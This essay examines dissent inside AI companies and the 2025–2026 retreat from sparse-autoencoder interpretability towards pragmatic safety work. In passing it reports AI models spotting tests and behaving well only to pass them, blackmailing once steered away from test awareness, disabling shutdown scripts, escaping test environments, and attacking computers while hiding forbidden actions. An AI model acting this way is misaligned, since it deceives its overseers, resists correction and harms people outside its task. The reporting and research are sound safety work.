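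Few of the doubters in earlier company histories left such a clear record. Anyone can go back to Hubinger's numbers and see what changed his mind. He also thanked 19 people for comments and discussion, including the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, so the argument had reached the top of the company. But he was asking for more of the kinds of safety research that Anthropic already did, including interpretability, and that is easier for a company to welcome than a call to stop its work. He called the popular plan to have AI do most alignment research "a very good plan" but argued that it was not enough.

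Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years in all, wanted the companies to stop racing. He resigned in September 2026 with a post accusing both of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought their safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. More than 100 million people saw his posts, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

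Hubinger, one of those who replied, said Coxon was right that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. In late November Axios still described him as the company's alignment lead, whereas a Nokia executive who said something comparable about its phones would probably have lost his job.

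Hubinger and Coxon apparently agree about the danger, but they still disagree, mainly about how Anthropic's presence affects its rivals. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent if Anthropic did not exist. Its safety research and example might reduce that by 4 percentage points, while its competition makes everyone hurry. Anthropic then makes the world safer if the hurry adds 2 points, but more dangerous if it adds 6. No experiment on a model can measure how much risk the hurry adds, and two people who know everything about the company's technology can still disagree about it.

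Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months before writing, thinks the company is badly placed to judge. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic justifies pushing ahead by distrusting its competitors, which gives it a reason to go on distrusting them, and that employees who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh says that a bias is hard to see when everyone around you is clever, well-meaning and shares it, and that only leaving made it clear.

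Van den Steen's model predicts this sort of agreement. But someone who leaves can still be biased. Zarkesh spent the next three months talking to safety researchers, journalists and people at other AI companies, many of whom have their own reasons to think badly of Anthropic. Still, Coxon independently made a similar observation, telling the Axios reporter that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

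An open culture may not be enough to bring out a doubt that someone cannot defend. Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, when it had about forty people in its office. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes his colleagues as brilliant and the leaders as very responsive to criticism. He did not see how the company's approach to alignment would work for more powerful models, but he could not win any of the arguments, so he decided to be more open-minded and swallowed his doubts. A junior researcher with a hunch will usually lose a debate to clever people who have thought about their position for years, even if the hunch is right.

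By November 2026, more than two dozen sources had told Axios about arguments at Anthropic and OpenAI over models much more powerful than any on sale. According to Mills, many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to keep the models for internal use or stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

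OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic thereby accepted an important part of the critics' case, since a company that uses a dangerous model in its own research is still exposed to it.

### What has open argument changed?

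Critics credit the companies with some sacrifices. Zarkesh lists three by Anthropic: it embedded outside evaluators in the company, delayed training its next leading model, and moved a substantial number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Zarkesh also praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text. Companies guard these figures closely because the figures reveal how fast their models are improving. Rivals could use them to agree on a shared limit on how fast they develop AI.

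The internal critics may have influenced these decisions, but any of several other events in 2026 could have led to the same ones. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Politicians were proposing new laws, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nobody outside the companies has seen minutes or a memo that would show which arguments mattered.

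The changes have also left Anthropic's main bet alone. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an outside campaigner on AI policy. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei admitted that the company could have handled several matters better. He said it had made real sacrifices for safety, including strict controls on biological information and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He argued that Anthropic could raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it was at the front.

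Calvin had complained in particular that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to pause under certain conditions, whatever its competitors did. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. He may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little, but such a commitment, like AstraZeneca's five questions, lets a sceptic stop work without winning over its supporters. At Anthropic a sceptic now has to persuade people, and those with the most influence have thought hardest about why the company should continue.

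Allowing open disagreement can make it easier for a company to continue with its bet. A researcher who is free to say that there is no plan may stay when he would have left if forced to pretend. The company keeps his labour and a knowledgeable critic it may badly need later, and it can cite his frankness as a sign of its own honesty. Whether the company has ever given up something it badly wanted because its staff spoke up would be a better measure of how it handles disagreement than how freely they speak. The best candidate so far is Anthropic's delay of training for one recent model, but the company told Axios that the delay was to allow for more security, which is only part of what the critics wanted.

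### What can outsiders know?

Reporters mostly hear from people who are unhappy enough to talk. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Even if 25 people spoke to Axios and all of them worked at Anthropic, they would be only about half a per cent of its staff. The sources actually came from at least two companies and from outside them. The Axios report is good evidence that serious arguments were going on, but it cannot show how many employees were on each side. Nolan's account of Anthropic's changing culture draws on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company.

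Employees at AI companies have a financial reason to stay quiet, whatever they think, because they own shares that may be worth millions and that fall in value if the public comes to believe the worst. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares, and said that he therefore had nothing to gain by making the company sound powerful, though he still had shares in OpenAI. His short stay also limited what he saw. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he predicted that it would have to.

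Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and told them that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. After the news site Vox reported this in May of that year, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares away. So for several years, silence from former OpenAI staff was weak evidence that they were satisfied.

Confidentiality also affects which stories people tell. Vendrov says he chose emotional moments partly because sharing them did not break the spirit of the agreements he had signed. Readers of his memoir therefore learn about a sleepless night but very little about the alignment methods he doubted. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher hired to work on Claude's character, wrote a long post about joining the company, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). In it he says that he showed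 the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and that he was speaking only for himself. But readers cannot know what he would have written if he had not expected anyone at Anthropic to see it first.

The most detailed record of any of these disputes comes from a lawsuit. Chatterjee's complaint quotes internal emails with dates and times, including some from colleagues who disagreed with him. His lawyers chose which emails to quote, and Google has not published the rest. But readers can compare his account of the chip tests with Goldie's and see where they conflict, which they can't do with an anonymous remark about executives being out of touch.

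### What does the law protect?

California has two laws that matter here, though neither was designed for scientific disagreement. The older one, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers to punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, even if they turn out to be wrong. Employees can report it to the government, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Chatterjee sued under this section, which is why he repeatedly states in his complaint that he suspected fraud and told his managers.

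The newer law, SB 53, has applied to developers of the most powerful AI models since January 2026. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe one of two things:

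- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, which roughly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.
- The company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by not following the safety framework that the law makes large developers publish.

Large developers must also give these employees a way to report such concerns anonymously, and update them every month on the company's response.

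SB 53 would not protect LeCun, because he was saying that language models would disappoint, not that they would cause a catastrophe. It probably would not cover Coxon either, because he trained models instead of assessing their risks, his warning was about the whole industry, and he made it on social media. Leike's complaint that his safety team was short of computing power would not be enough on its own. But if a company promised computing power in its published safety framework and then broke that promise, a member of the team could report a breach of the law. Companies that foresee this may promise less in their frameworks.

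Neither law protects researchers who say only that their company has backed the wrong method. They can gain protection by saying that the company is deceiving its customers or investors about the method. This gives them a reason to turn a claim about an algorithm, which colleagues could test, into an accusation against those colleagues. Chatterjee's case depends on such an accusation, which Google disciplined him for making.

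Lawmakers could hardly fix this by protecting every technical objection. A company must be able to end a project and reassign the people who believed in it, and a court is not qualified to decide whether simulated annealing is better than reinforcement learning.

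## How did AI companies come to revise their bet on interpretability?

The argument over interpretability is among the best documented disputes over method at AI companies, because the people who lost faith in a method published their reasons. In 2023 and 2024, much of the field worked on one tool, the sparse autoencoder. Google DeepMind cut back its research on the tool in March 2025, after a far simpler method outperformed it, and by the end of that year the company had given up the larger aim behind the research. Anthropic, which had done much to make the tool popular, announced in December 2026 that its interpretability team had also changed direction.

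### The original bet

AI companies train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, rather than by writing rules for it to follow. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the model gives one answer rather than another. Amodei credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the pieces of such a model. Researchers now call this work ambitious interpretability, and its goal is to fully reverse-engineer a model into parts that people can understand.

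Much of interpretability's appeal was safety. A model that had learned to deceive its developers could give harmless answers and harmless explanations of them. If researchers knew which internal parts handled deception, they could monitor those parts directly. Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (October 2023) that it hoped eventually to monitor and steer models from the inside. It called the programme "one of our longest-term research bets on AI safety".

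Neurons, the simple units that make up much of a model, were the obvious parts to start with, but they seemed hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata, who studied image models with Olah, describes the difficulty in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). The most famous example was a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked worse. In 2023 Anthropic had a person score neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not guess what it did. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

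The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Suppose a model has only two neurons but has to keep track of three subjects. It can give each subject its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

- chemistry: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- law: (−0.5, −0.87)

A passage about cooking, at strength 2, produces the activity (−1, 1.73). Neither number represents a single topic. For example, the second rises for cooking and falls for law.

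The subjects also interfere with each other. A later part of the model can read the amount of chemistry from the first number, which is 1 for a passage with chemistry at strength 1. If the passage also has cooking at strength 1, the first number falls to 0.5, and the reading for chemistry is half what it should be. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are absent most of the time, as they are in ordinary text. Real models have thousands of dimensions, enough for a huge number of directions that barely overlap.

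### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that they train to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Given the activity *x*, it calculates how active each feature is, and then uses those features to rebuild *x*:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

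ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_d is the direction belonging to one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over a great many passages of text:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the SAE's features, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researchers choose.

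In the example with two neurons, an SAE with three features could rebuild (−1, 1.73) as cooking at strength 2. It could also use cooking at 3, chemistry at 1 and law at 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which represents the passage as being about cooking alone.

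The penalty also makes feature values slightly too low. If λ is 0.2 and the correct value for cooking is 2, the penalty is 0.40. Lowering the value to 1.9 reduces the penalty to 0.38 and adds a squared error of 0.01, for a total of 0.39. Google DeepMind's SAEs avoided this by penalizing the number of active features instead of their total strength.

The loss does not reward features for making sense to people, so researchers find out what a feature means afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. They can also have a language model write an explanation from those passages and then use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new ones. Many features were surprisingly easy to understand. Anthropic found in 2023 that it could choose the level of detail by changing the number of features, with larger sets showing subtler properties.

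The flaws of SAEs were well known by the beginning of 2025. Features often responded weakly to text unrelated to their supposed meaning. Some also had odd gaps where a more specific feature activated instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" if the SAE also had a snake feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these and other difficulties. Its co-authors included Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic, so the people closest to the bet were open about its problems. But knowing the flaws did not settle whether they should fix the SAEs or stop working on them.

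### Google DeepMind tests its own tool

Google DeepMind's team had released a public set of SAEs, called Gemma Scope, and spent much of 2024 trying to improve them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team then looked for a task that SAEs ought to do well. They wanted to be able to score it objectively, and they wanted it to matter to people who did not care about interpretability. They published their results in March 2025.

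The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a model. This can be difficult because users disguise harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The researchers also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contained. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

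They expected SAEs to do best on these unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should have been less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data.

The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. It multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and don't need to know what any of the numbers mean.

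The probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

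Another comparison suggested that this was because the SAE had discarded information the probe needed. The researchers trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. This lowered the probe's score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the retrained SAE. With a drop of 0.048, the probe put about one pair in twenty in the wrong order, while the ordinary probe got at most one in a thousand wrong.

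SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data while building the detectors. One of the best features for picking out harmless prompts responded to question marks, because some harmless prompts included questions while all the harmful ones were instructions. The researchers corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks.

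Kantamneni and Engels (2025) ran a broader comparison at the same time. They tested detectors under conditions that might favour SAEs, including very little data and wrongly labelled examples, and found that SAEs had no consistent advantage. Simple methods were also about as good as SAEs at finding false clues in a dataset. They warned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that newer SAEs with better reconstruction scores might not be any better at tasks people care about.

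Some results favored SAEs. Anthropic researchers found that they had a slight advantage in detecting dangerous biology questions, and another group found them better at spotting personal information, except in English-only text. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their own prediction, because harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could perform worse.

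These researchers questioned whether their test was suitable, which may sound like an excuse after a failure, but they still reduced their SAE work. Other groups had also had poor results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperformed other methods.

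That is a sound way to reason about several weak tests. One failure is no reason to abandon a research programme, but several should make even a firm believer less confident, as in the earlier example of a method that failed three tests. The failures are weaker evidence if they share a cause, such as everyone testing the same imperfect SAEs.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they would pause basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but keep using them, and might resume that research if somebody solved the main problems. They also thought the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs.

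### From full understanding to proxy tasks

Nanda's doubts went beyond SAEs. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, said Nanda had moved away from hoping that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. Nanda thought that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would still be valuable, as long as other safety methods filled the gaps.

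His team at Google DeepMind made the change official that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Pragmatic interpretability means using any method that works on a model's internals to solve a defined safety problem, without trying to understand the model fully. The team also no longer insisted on looking inside the model if reading its written reasoning was enough to answer the question.

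The team advised researchers to choose a real goal first, such as detecting deception in future models, then find a proxy task for it on today's models and try the simplest methods before inventing new ones. Researchers who preferred to follow their curiosity could do so for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether they had found anything.

In the document, the team questioned how it had evaluated its own SAE research. During 2024 it had judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could make models understandable. If a new design cut the unexplained part of a model's activity from 20 to 15 per cent, for example, nobody could say what the remaining 15 per cent contained, or how small the unexplained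 part had to be before an SAE became useful. The harmful-intent test had shown that even a small loss could include important information.

Measures of how understandable the features were could also mislead. Smith and colleagues pointed out that an SAE could get an excellent average score by having thousands of easily explained features for particular pairs of words, even if a few unintelligible features accounted for nearly all of its performance.

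The team thought it had learned far more from proxy tasks. SAEs were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal sign of whether a model has any information about a person it is asked about. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, collecting examples and training a probe worked better. This limits what the harmful-intent test can show, because a linear probe needs labelled examples and researchers can't label examples of a danger they haven't imagined.

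The team also described a case where it needed no special tools. In an experiment, Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like an instinct for survival. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told it that the shutdown did, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even when given such an instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

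Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies without first writing that it will. The team responded by repeatedly asking how the task might differ from the real goal. This approach depends on researchers being good critics of their own work.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example of pragmatic work came from a competitor. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran it through its usual alignment tests, which put a model in invented situations where it could do something harmful, such as blackmail. The measured rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, but Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them.

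Lindsey and a small group at Anthropic tried to make the model less aware that it was being tested. They subtracted a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's activity on two contrasting prompts. Suppose part of the model's activity is (3, 1) on a prompt that sounds like a test and (1, 1) on a similar prompt that sounds like real use. The difference, (2, 0), is a rough direction for "this is a test". If the activity during an evaluation is (2.5, 4), subtracting the vector gives (0.5, 4), which removes most of the activity in that direction and leaves the second number unchanged.

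Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8 per cent of cases when researchers subtracted such a vector. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this kind of job. Nanda used the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), to argue for simple methods and measurable tasks.

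The 8 per cent figure may be too high, because the vector might contain more than awareness of tests. Subtracting it could also push the model towards misbehaviour and produce blackmail that would never occur in real use. Google DeepMind's team raised this possibility but thought it unlikely. The team also reported that several vectors stopped the model mentioning tests without bringing out any blackmail. Researchers who kept whichever vector produced the most blackmail would exaggerate the danger, so they have to choose one by how well it hides the test from the model.

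The case also only partly fits the DeepMind team's own recipe, because Lindsey's group did not begin with a proxy task. Someone steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, out of curiosity, and found that it blackmailed more. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help while looking for one. The DeepMind team thought his group could work this way because it had good judgement and early access to models that nobody else had examined.

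### The case for carrying on

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), speaking only for himself. He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. The values are clues that are easy to combine into a false explanation. A debugger, which lets a programmer stop the program and look at everything, often shows that several assumptions were wrong at once.

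His other argument was that the most dangerous AI systems may look very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who understand why a fix works have some idea of when it will fail.

Gao also argued that ambitious research could measure its progress. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of it and see how much worse the model performs. On the strictest versions of this test, every existing method scores zero. He took this to mean that the field had plenty of room to improve and should reward papers for meeting stricter standards. A sceptic could take the same scores as evidence that full understanding is out of reach.

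Gao's best evidence was a comparison with a well-known 2022 study, which traced how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The explanation involved more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI's group had since explained behaviours of about the same complexity with around half a dozen channels and neurons, but it had done so by training new models with very few connections, which are easier to understand. Gao thought the method could be extended to existing models, and his next target was an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

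One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, so "full understanding" was probably impossible. Also, when researchers switch off one part of a model to see what it does, other parts may take over its work and hide the effect. A more sympathetic reader worried about companies acting on what pragmatic methods find. If a company trains a model until a deception detector stops going off, it may only have taught the model to deceive in ways the detector misses, whereas someone who understood the cause of the deception could remove it.

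Google DeepMind's team had already called ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and conceded that it could not rule out success with more time. It did not want the work to stop, but was arguing about what additional researchers should work on. It thought curiosity-driven work attracted more people than it deserved, because many researchers enjoy it most.

The two sides disagreed less about the state of the science than about how much time is left. The DeepMind team wanted results within about ten years and cared especially about the possibility that very powerful AI would arrive in two to five. A programme that needs ten years and has a 20 per cent chance of success may still be the best use of a researcher's time if the danger is fifteen years away, but it will almost certainly finish too late if the danger is four years away. Gao could reply that AI systems may soon do much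 of the research, so ten years of work would take less time.

### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, reopened a question that both sides had treated as mostly settled. He argued that researchers had misunderstood why neurons looked so confusing and that most of them are readable after all, which would mean the field had spent years building tools to solve a problem that barely existed.

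Cammarata also rejected some of his own evidence. In 2019 he and Olah found a car detector in an image model that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and this finding became the standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the model recovers the car from those neurons. He says he never saw another example and knows of no published one. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, while 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret.

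He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds to both the letters "diy" and the phrase "do it yourself" has one job if jobs are defined by meaning, but two if they are defined by spelling.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering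 models, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, just as SAEs had done less well than simple supervised methods.

Others are unconvinced, or only partly convinced. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supported Cammarata partly by showing that a model needs few of its neurons at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), published under a pseudonym, pointed out that those figures came from one model, and measured 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In one family, the share fell from 38 to 21.5 per cent, yet the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An explanation that involves so many neurons may be hard to follow even if each neuron is clear. Linsefors (2026)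 takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She thinks models compress concepts in the running record that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

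If Cammarata is right, SAEs were unnecessary, and full understanding may be closer than Google DeepMind's team thought when it gave up on that goal. The team had tested whether SAEs worked, but not whether they were needed. For years almost nobody seems to have rechecked the early examples, perhaps because so much later work assumed they were correct.

### Anthropic's new priorities

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a complete account of how models work, which meant breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. In the year before the update, the team moved much of its effort to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

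Lindsey first gives reasons based on Anthropic's needs. Developers monitor models largely by reading their answers and written reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers have more reason to examine a model's internals if it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

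Anthropic has also had to explain incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. To prevent a repeat, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, or what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into these investigations. The team also wants to predict the effects of training, because efforts to improve Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow situations.

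Anthropic has kept some basic science, mainly on how models think and how what they learn in training carries over to new situations. Much of this work describes models at a higher level than individual components. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into ordinary text, which is much easier to read than a list of features but may be hard to check. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. It measures how small changes in the model's activity would affect what comes later, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the activity into groups and mostly ignoring those that gave poor readings.

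Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool and introduced a new version. But Anthropic, like Google DeepMind, seems to have gone from treating them as the foundation of its interpretability programme to treating them as one tool among many.

### What changed their minds?

Failed tests best explain Google DeepMind's decision to cut back its work on SAEs. The researchers describe what they had expected and why the results surprised them, and they made the cut at once. They had built the SAEs themselves, so they had reason to hope for a better result. The rival method, a linear probe, takes very little time or money to train, so they could find out that SAEs performed worse without asking a director for thousands of chips.

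The same tests explain much less of the later decision to give up on full reverse-engineering. Gao and Cammarata both argue, in different ways, that a tool's failure does not show that the goal is impossible. The arrival of more capable models probably mattered more to this decision. According to Google DeepMind's team, researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when they noticed a test, but saw almost no sign of it before 2025. Once models did this, researchers had something urgent to study and a way to measure success. The March decision came months before the Sonnet 4.5 result, so that result cannot have caused it, and the team says that its views came from many projects and did not depend on that one.

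At Anthropic, the needs of safety work seem to have been the strongest influence. A company that has to explain why its model broke into somebody's computer cannot wait for a complete theory of neural networks, and this would be true even if SAEs had performed best on every test.

There is less public evidence of internal dissent. The DeepMind team thanked Rohin Shah, a colleague who had co-written the March report, for "being right about many of these points well before we were". It also thanked several outside critics and said that its own members still disagreed about how much basic science to do. So at least one insider seems to have held the team's later view long before the team adopted it. But nobody has published what he said, who disagreed with him or how long the team took to change its mind.

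At Anthropic, the man who announced the new priorities had been leading a five-person group that already worked this way in 2025, so the company had in effect tried a second approach on a small scale before making it a priority. The public record does not show whether the group's success persuaded everyone else, or whether some researchers who still wanted full understanding were overruled. It also does not show how many people or chips either company moved from one kind of work to the other.

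It also cannot settle whether the companies' business interests played a part. Google DeepMind's team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to choose its work. That may well be true, but researchers with that freedom can still know what their employer will appreciate. A company can more easily see the value of work that helps it check its next model before release than of a theory that might take ten years. Outsiders would need to see budget discussions or earlier drafts of the plans to tell whether business interests influenced the change.

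The two companies also did not reach their conclusions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers commented on a draft of the DeepMind team's argument, and both Lindsey and Nanda commented on Gao's.

Outsiders can check Lindsey's statement against results. Research chosen because it should help within 18 months ought to have helped by June 2028. By then, Gao's group may also have shown whether anyone can fully explain a model as simple as GPT-1.

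## Does it matter that a few companies do much of the interpretability research?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved interpretability researchers towards near-term safety work. A mistake shared by both teams would affect nearly the whole field if they make up most of it, but would matter much less if dozens of other groups are still trying other ideas.

### How concentrated is the field?

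The best comparison of companies with universities covers AI safety as a whole, of which interpretability is one part. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked at generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of the papers as being about safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities.

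Strauss and colleagues counted generative AI papers of every kind, dividing the credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. By that count, the universities had 3,578 papers, averaging 22 citations each, and the companies had 1,527, averaging 78. Anthropic had only 62 papers, but they averaged 131 citations.

Citation totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. The database apparently missed one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total by nearly three-quarters. The comparison also covers only those eleven institutions, so it leaves out the non-profits and start-ups that do a good deal of interpretability research.

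It is also unclear what a citation measures. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by big technology companies are cited more, are more insular, and favour recent work more in their citations. People may cite a company's paper because it is good, or because they work with its authors.

Interpretability papers are hard to count directly because much of the field publishes preprints, blog posts and web pages, which indexes of academic journals mostly leave out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched one large index, the Web of Science, for "mechanistic interpretability", the usual name for research into how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. It found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. OpenAlex, the much broader database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no Anthropic papers, so they collected those from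 the company's website.

Estimates of the number of researchers are rough. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers take models apart to see how they work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked in all of technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. If both figures are right, between a sixth and a third of them work on reverse engineering. The survey entry doesn't say how many reverse engineering researchers work for the big companies. Its short list of names includes Chris Olah of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI, as well as David Bau of Northeastern University and several people from non-profits.

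The 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues is better evidence that expertise is widespread. Only five of its 29 authors listed Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their employer, and one of those five had done the work before joining. Nine were at universities, six were at Apollo Research, and the rest were at other non-profits and small companies. Apollo put the review together for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The authors are not a random sample, because Apollo wanted a range of views and big companies may discourage their staff from spending time on outside reviews.

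Interpretability researchers seem to be fairly spread out, while the attention goes to a few companies. To judge a scientific bet, it would be most useful to know how many separate decisions the field makes about which methods to back, but nobody seems to have counted them. Twenty university groups that all use a tool one company released may have made only one such decision between them.

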